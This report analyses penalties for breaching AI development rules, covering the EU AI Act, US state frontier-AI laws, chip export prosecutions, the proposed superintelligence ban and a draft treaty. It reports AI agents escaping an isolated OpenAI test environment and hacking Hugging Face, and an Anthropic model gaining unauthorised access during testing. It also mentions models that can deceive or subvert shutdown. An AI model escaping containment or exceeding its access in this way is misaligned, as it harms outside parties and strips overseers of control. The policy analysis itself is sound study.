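# Penalties for Breaking Restrictions on AI Development, and the Problem of Detecting Covert AI Research

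## What is restricted, and what are the penalties for?

Restrictions on AI development are legal rules that forbid, limit, or set conditions on building certain AI systems. The European Union has such rules in force for the most capable general-purpose models. Members of the US Congress have introduced bills that go further, and campaigners have drafted treaties that would require governments to stop some AI research. The strictest proposals target superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though legal definitions vary. Any such rule needs penalties, and which penalties are fair depends a good deal on what the rule forbids.

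### What goes into an advanced model

Developers make a modern AI model by running a learning procedure on a very large amount of data, usually using thousands of specialised chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) identify three technical inputs in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, namely data, algorithms (the learning procedures) and computing power, or compute. Skilled people are a fourth input because they are needed to combine the other three.

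Rules can target any of these. EU law makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and the draft treaties cover algorithms and people by restricting research. But most existing and proposed rules focus on compute because, as Sastry and colleagues explain, it is easier to control. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and sellers can refuse to ship. A building with thousands of chips also draws a conspicuous amount of electricity. Few companies can make the best chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-speed memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

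Compute is also easy to put a number on. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the compute that goes into a training run is the total of all such operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating it:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over 23 days. The European Commission estimates that a run of this size costs tens of millions of euros.

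Some rules limit the hardware a person may hold rather than the work done on it. These rules usually measure hardware in H100-equivalents, which count chips by their performance relative to an H100, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

### Kinds of restriction, from mildest to strictest

The mildest rules only require developers to report what they are doing. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will use more than 10^25 FLOP in training. Because companies reserve their chips well in advance, the notice can be due before training starts.

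A licence goes further, since the developer has to wait for an answer. No clear example is in force for advanced AI, but a US Senate bill comes close. Under the bill, as MIRI describes it in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, companies could not deploy the most advanced systems until they had disclosed essentially everything about them to a federal evaluation programme. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, and it supports the bill. Sastry and colleagues report that critics of licensing fear it would shut out small competitors and give large ones influence over the regulator.

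Limits on chip sales restrict AI research indirectly, by withholding the equipment it needs. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it revised the rules a year later. The rules did not cover gaming chips, because the target was data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US Senate, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress has passed safety legislation.

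Compute thresholds are harder to rank. A threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal consequence follows, which can be anything from filling in a form to a complete prohibition. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would make training illegal above a specific threshold. These thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also includes the 10^24 figure and is useful here because it spells out nearly every step.

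| Training compute | Rule | What follows above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | If Anyone Builds It draft treaty | The state reports the run before it starts | Draft |
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | A model that generates language, images or video normally counts as "general-purpose" and carries basic duties | In force, non-binding |
| 10^24 FLOP | If Anyone Builds It draft treaty | Ban | Draft |
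| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of "systemic risk": notification, testing, incident reports, security | In force |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 | Report to the government | Revoked |
| 10^27 FLOP | Two proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten | Ban | Proposal |

A training-compute threshold is a proxy for what lawmakers worry about, a model's capabilities, and it is becoming less accurate. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem or make many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, a model designed to rely on such methods might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to do what otherwise takes 10^26. More models will also cross any fixed threshold as training compute grows, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the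 end of 2028. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. Adjustments can keep the threshold relevant, but they complicate punishment, because people have to know where the threshold is before they can be blamed for crossing it.

Some restrictions ban a capability itself rather than a proxy for it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so.

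Research bans apply earlier in AI development than the other restrictions, and they cover work that may never produce a model. The draft treaty restricts several kinds of research, including work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training on consumer hardware or scattered machines. An international agency would classify each activity as "controlled" research, which could continue under supervision, or "banned" research. Teaching, funding, or publishing banned research would also be prohibited.

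### Who imposes which penalty

The EU uses administrative fines. A regulator investigates, decides the case and sets the amount, and the company can then contest the fine in court. Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply.

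Civil penalties are also money paid to the state. In the United States, a government lawyer typically sues for them and a judge decides, although some agencies can impose them directly. The government only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. The Senate bill that MIRI describes would impose civil penalties of at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

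Criminal penalties require a prosecutor, a court and proof beyond reasonable doubt. This is a heavier burden than the other two routes impose, but only criminal penalties can include prison. The Sanders summary proposes sentences of up to 20 years. A conviction also carries a personal stigma that a fine on a company does not impose on its staff, so criminal law examines the defendant's state of mind more closely than the other two routes do.

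### What the offender knew

The clearest definitions of the mental states that an offence can require are in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on. It recognises four mental states. Strict liability is a separate category, under which the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant.

Suppose a law forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and borrows the Commission's counting rules. An engineer runs 10,000 H100s at half speed for 20 days, which comes to about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, under the limit. But her team also used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate artificial training text and kept only the best tenth. The Commission's guidelines count all of that compute, including what was spent on discarded samples, if the text is not publicly accessible. In that case the total is about 1.06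 × 10^25 FLOP, and she has broken the law.

She acted *purposely* if she meant to cross the limit. If she had no wish to cross it but had done the full calculation and started anyway, she acted *knowingly*. If a colleague warned her about the artificial text and she went ahead without checking, she acted with *recklessness*, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If she never thought of the risk but should have, she was *negligent*. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small arithmetic error would not be enough. Under *strict liability*, she would be liable whatever her state of mind, even if she had checked every figure twice and the mistake came from a faulty usage log.

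A law that punishes only knowing violations gives engineers a reason to avoid the calculation that would reveal one. The Code partly closes this gap by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes otherwise. Strict liability closes it completely but also punishes people who were careful, and the Code largely confines it to minor offences. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. The EU can fine AI developers for negligent as well as intentional breaches, which is a low bar by the standards of criminal law but fairly ordinary for a regulator.

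Ignorance of the limit would not normally be a defence for the engineer. The Code makes an exception for someone who reasonably relies on an official interpretation that later turns out to be wrong. That could matter here, because compute rules depend heavily on official guidance about what to count. For instance, when a developer distils a smaller model from a larger "parent" model, the Commission's guidelines leave out the compute that went into the parent. They also allow estimates a 30% margin of error, and state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

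### How a treaty reaches a person

A treaty binds the states that join it. It does not, as a rule, create a crime for which a prosecutor could charge our engineer, and in most countries a legislature has to do that separately. (EU regulations are unusual in this respect: the AI Act applies directly to companies.)

Under the draft treaty, each state promises not to conduct training above 10^24 FLOP or allow anyone within its jurisdiction to do so. It must also create or empower a domestic agency to penalise researchers and organisations that carry out restricted research, and pass whatever statutes the agency needs. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and sufficient to deter others. The draft doesn't specify fines or prison terms, so one country could fine a researcher and another could jail her for the same violation, and both would comply. A state that fails to do its part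 faces more inspections, the loss of its AI hardware, sanctions, and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action against its data centres.

In one annotation to the draft, MIRI's writers suggest exploring a more direct route, which is to widen the definition of crimes against humanity, an offence the International Criminal Court can try, to cover a researcher who deliberately sets out to build superintelligence. They give the idea one sentence and say they are not well-versed in international law.

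### What a penalty is for

The draft treaty's stated aim for penalties is deterrence, meaning that the prospect of punishment should persuade other people not to try. A penalty can also stop the offender from continuing. Prison can do this, but so can seizing a company's chips, withdrawing its licence or dissolving it, perhaps more reliably, since a convicted researcher's colleagues may still have the hardware. The third aim is to express condemnation. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, whereas a criminal conviction makes clear to everyone, including other researchers, that the act was wrong. A penalty that serves one of these aims may fail another. A fine large enough to deter a small laboratory may leave a rich one free to continue, and a long sentence for an honest miscount would condemn someone who had done little to deserve it.

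The first of two recurring difficulties is that people can hide the work. The thresholds now in law rest largely on developers' own reports, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check those reports. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, on the order of a million may be untraceable to an owner. They also note that a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Running at half speed, those chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under eight months. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) examined ten ways to catch violators and concluded that no single one is foolproof.

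The other difficulty is that the harm people fear may be irreversible. Most penalties come after the damage, and that usually works because someone is left to punish the offender and compensate the victims. The draft treaty's preamble refers to "the deaths of all people". People bitterly dispute whether that fear is sound, but a law written in response to it has to punish earlier steps, such as a training run over a numerical limit, an undeclared cluster of 17 H100s, or a paper on more efficient training. Any one of these might do no harm, which makes a severe sentence harder to justify, and each is much easier to hide than a finished superintelligence would be.

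## What penalties do laws in force carry, and have they been used?

The AI-specific laws that the EU and three US states have passed require the largest developers to publish how they handle severe risks, report accidents and keep their own commitments. Violations carry financial penalties. The laws do not prohibit anyone from training a more capable model. Prison terms come from the US controls on exporting AI chips, which belong to an older branch of law that prosecutors have used far more.

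### Who can be fined, and for what

California acted first, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year face its civil penalties. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists four violations that can incur them: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the developer's own "frontier AI framework", which explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (California Legislature,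 2025).

Under the framework rule, a company writes the standard that the state later holds it to. This may well reward vagueness, because a precise framework gives the company more commitments it can be penalized for breaking. But lawmakers had a modest aim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some power to check their claims.

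New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later violation from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The Act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

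Illinois copied most of this in SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the first US law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028, and skipping one violates the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Developers in Illinois and New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California allows 15 days.

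The EU's AI Act sets one scale of fines for providers of general-purpose models and a higher one for a short list of banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Those bans concern what people do with AI, and none limits how capable a model may be.

| Law | Who pays | Main breaches | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Missing documents, prohibited statements, unreported incidents, departing from own framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | January 2026 |
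| New York RAISE Act | Same revenue line | Similar | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same revenue line | Similar, plus failing to obtain an audit | $1 million, then up to $3 million | State attorney general | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Breach of model duties; refusing or misleading the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
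| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Whoever supplies or uses the system | Engaging in a banned practice | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | Mainly national authorities | Bans February 2025; fines August 2025 |

None of these laws sets a penalty for the researcher who ran the experiment or the manager who approved it. The revenue threshold in the state laws effectively limits their fines to companies. The AI Act can apply to an individual, but only one who supplies or uses a system in their own right, and it has no prison terms. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, SB 53 lets covered whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates against them, whereas New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits to enforce their Acts.

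SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for late incident reports, so a company could owe a penalty for an honest oversight, although the amount would depend on the severity of the violation.

### A maximum fine next to a training run

The smallest training run that brings a company under SB 53 uses just over 10^26 FLOP, or about 56 million chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $112 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. California's maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1% of that cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues projected in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The maximum penalty would be less than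 0.1% of the cost of such a run.

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to press reports, so the company took in the equivalent of California's maximum penalty about every 40 minutes. The EU bases its fines on the preceding financial year's turnover, and 3% of $13 billion is $390 million. That is more than three times the cost of the threshold run and over a third of the cost of a billion-dollar one.

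A company that ignores several duties can owe several penalties. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which could cost a developer far more than the fine. Still, a fixed maximum of $1 million, unlike one set as a percentage, shrinks relative to the business as the industry grows. Whether either maximum deters violations also depends on the chance of being caught.

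### The Hugging Face break-in

New York's and Illinois's AI laws are not yet in effect, and no penalty under California's SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026. The accusations so far have come from outside government. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*), and the disagreement was largely about how to read the framework's wording. In September, the group accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

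A much more serious event fell outside SB 53's reporting rule. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. AI agents using those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and the broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI took days longer to connect the attack to its own tests.

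At a legislative hearing in August, a deputy director of California's emergency services office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Under the law's definitions, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, also in August.

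### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes that are not specific to AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares.

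The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models it was testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and told the public that it kept such tests under strict control. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing and had publicly disclosed 27 of them. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

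Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the state also alleges deception, and California courts can count each misleading message as a separate violation. Counting this way led to a $302 million penalty in a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants.

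The court orders may matter more than the money. SB 53 lets OpenAI decide how to isolate and monitor experimental models, whereas a judge could impose requirements and punish disobedience as contempt of court. If Bonta wins, a general consumer law will have restricted AI development more tightly than SB 53, which California wrote for that purpose. But the allegations remain unproven, and it is unclear whether nuisance law covers software testing.

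Several states have also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

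The Florida Attorney General has asked a court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. The suit relies on consumer-protection law and concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not how OpenAI develops its models. Still, it shows that a state can try to hold an executive liable without an AI statute that names executives.

### The EU's first cases, and the research exemption

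The European Commission has been looking into the same break-in, along with an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry in October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

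As of 6 December, the European Commission had not accused OpenAI or Anthropic of a breach or fined either company. It said publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January.

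The Act's research exemption could block a fine, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing, and called it a stretch to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. On his reading, the Act exempts the conduct the Commission most wants to examine.

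An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not intervene during testing but could act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the plans also told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Act's text partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would be strange to include if development were wholly exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an unintended break-out fits that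 definition poorly. Scannell's reading seems stronger for an experimental model that the company has never sold. The Commission has a better case if it can tie the failure to a provider's continuing duties for models already on the market.

The Commission can also fine a company under Article 101 for withholding information after a formal request, or for answering with incorrect or misleading information. A company could therefore be fined during an investigation even if the original incident turned out to be exempt, although it would presumably contest whether the request was lawful.

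### Export controls, where prison is possible

US law on chip exports is much harsher. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully exports a controlled item without the required licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to anyone who wilfully attempts the export, conspires in it, or aids it, so brokers and executives can face the same penalties as the person who ships the goods. To prove wilfulness, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that the defendant knew which regulation it broke. This is a higher bar than usual, because ignorance of the law is normally no defence.

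The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose civil penalties without proving intent. The maximum per violation is about $375,000 at 2025 rates or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An unlawful sale of $100 million in chips could therefore bring a civil penalty of $200 million, far more than the criminal fine. The bureau can also bar the offender from exporting.

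The biggest AI chip case by value became public in March 2026. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a cover for customers in China, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors say the men deceived inspectors by filling warehouses with non-working copies of the servers that had already left. When the case was announced, Liaw and Sun had been arrested and Chang was a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

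In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation based in Texas. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million in payments was traced to China. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the US arm of a Beijing technology company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company. In that part of the scheme, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company called Sandkyan.

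The other two cases are smaller. In August 2025 prosecutors in California charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whose company, ALX Solutions, allegedly sent chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China through Singapore and Malaysia. One lead came from a US export officer in Singapore, who could not find a declared customer at its listed address. In November prosecutors in Florida charged four men who had allegedly used a sham property firm to buy chips for China and received about $3.9 million from China. The group had shipped 400 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip, before law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

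Most of these defendants are sellers and middlemen. The four cases include no charge against a researcher for training a model with the chips, and the Act would be poorly suited to such a charge because its offence is moving the goods. Government policy also shifted on the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, when President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Selling them without a licence remained a crime, but the announcement weakened the message that such sales are inherently dangerous.

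### How much of the smuggling do the cases cover?

Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4.2 billion. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

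The alleged diversion in the four cases, completed or attempted, totals about $700 million, counting only the $510 million of the Supermicro case that the indictment ties most directly to China. That is about a sixth of the median estimate for 2024. The comparison is rough because most of the charged shipments were in 2025, and some never arrived. Counting the full $2.5 billion of server purchases instead would raise the share to well over half.

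The estimate is the less reliable of the two figures in this calculation. At its low end, 10,000 chips would be worth $300 million, less than half of what prosecutors have charged. If the true number was 300,000, the chips would be worth $9 billion and the cases would cover about 8% of that. Most of the charged value comes from a single indictment, so before March 2026 the same calculation would have made enforcement look several times weaker.

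## What would the proposed bans punish, and is the offence clear enough?

No law in force makes it a crime to train a more capable AI model. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would do so, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its wording is still worth studying because anyone drafting a later ban will also have to define a machine that does not yet exist, and the definition must be precise enough to send someone to prison for building it.

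British campaigners are trying something similar. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the nonprofit ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills from individual members of Parliament rarely become law in the UK.

### What S. 5493 would forbid

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, one definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. The sponsors seem to have adjusted the wording late, since the one-page summary that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders released on 3 September also included systems that only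 *matched* human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the later wording, a system as good as a competent professional at most tasks might not be a superintelligence, though it would probably break one of the bill's other rules.

One of those rules bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and they include the capacity to:

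- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- give "uplift" to someone designing a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, meaning help that takes them beyond what they could do alone
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) is the source for the last three.

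The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk, so a training run that a company must report to the European Commission would be illegal in the United States during the pause. The length of the pause is hard to predict. Stan reports that it would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could presumably prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

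Reason lists the banned acts for systems with a precursor characteristic as developing, possessing, funding and deploying them, and deployment includes use only inside the company. The ban on funding could reach investors who do no development themselves. The ban on possession matters most for models that already exist, because a company that legally trained one before the ban would still have it, as would anyone who downloaded a model that its developer released to the public.

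The maximum prison term of 20 years would apply "in some cases", according to Cappelletti. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. According to the 3 September summary, the penalties would also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the rules. The summary compared the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

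### Do today's models already break it?

Schlangen argues that today's models already have abilities the bill would ban. The best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the banned list. In early November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, as Reason concedes, but a system that automates research would qualify regardless of how much it speeds research up.

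A judge would start with the bill's text, since a press release does not define a statute's terms. "Automate" could mean taking over the whole research process, in which case a developer could plausibly say that its models can't do that yet. It could also mean taking over parts of the process, and then the ban would cover ordinary software that tries out training settings overnight. Other traits can also be read broadly. Any chatbot that can write a murderer's false alibi for a detective story can deceive humans, in the sense that it can produce a convincing lie, and a coding agent that edits its own configuration file has modified its own functions.

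The hacking trait is less open to dispute, because some existing models have it on almost any reading. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also attacked at least one other company. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed intrusions by their models during testing.

The sponsors may not see this as a mistake. Sanders told reporters that it would be "irresponsible" to let companies make their products more advanced when their own leaders admit that control is slipping. Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe. If they are right, a list that covered only future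 systems would come too late.

But Casar has also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. According to the 3 September summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. This suggests that the sponsors expect the owners of existing models to fix them, not to go to prison for having them. For that to work, the law would have to give owners time to comply, and compliance would have to be possible. Removing a capability can be difficult. For example, a model that can find security flaws so that programmers can repair them has most of the capabilities needed to exploit them.

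The required mental state would give developers only limited protection. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. If courts read recklessness as the Model Penal Code does, a prosecutor would need to show that a developer knew of the risk of producing a banned trait and went ahead anyway. Developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. But if existing models already have several of the traits, everyone who trains a stronger one knows of the risk. The requirement would therefore protect a developer whose model gained a new and unexpected ability, but it would do little for those who train stronger models as the rest of the industry does.

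### How the draft treaty describes the same thing

MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence in terms close to the bill's second definition, as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so under the draft, AI development is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's training limits without the international agency's permission.

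The draft limits the training of a model to 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. Without the second limit, a laboratory could take a legal model and keep improving it. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities that the agency can monitor.

A presumption like this works between states, which can agree to treat each other's conduct however they like, but it would fail in an American criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that jurors may not be told to presume the intent that a crime requires, because the prosecution has to prove it. Congress could avoid this problem by making it a crime to knowingly exceed the limit, with no mention of superintelligence.

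Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would advance the most capable AI or make the treaty harder to enforce. It covers five areas:

- better ways of making frontier models, including their architecture, their training procedures and the preparation of their data
- training spread across many sites, or adapted to consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better manufacturing of AI chips
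- faster or cheaper chip designs

These categories are extremely broad. A graduate student who finds a slightly better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, has arguably improved the way people make frontier models. She could not tell from the treaty's text alone whether she had done anything wrong, because that depends on whether the international agency classifies her work as banned or controlled. If it is controlled, the state must monitor it and open it to the agency's review.

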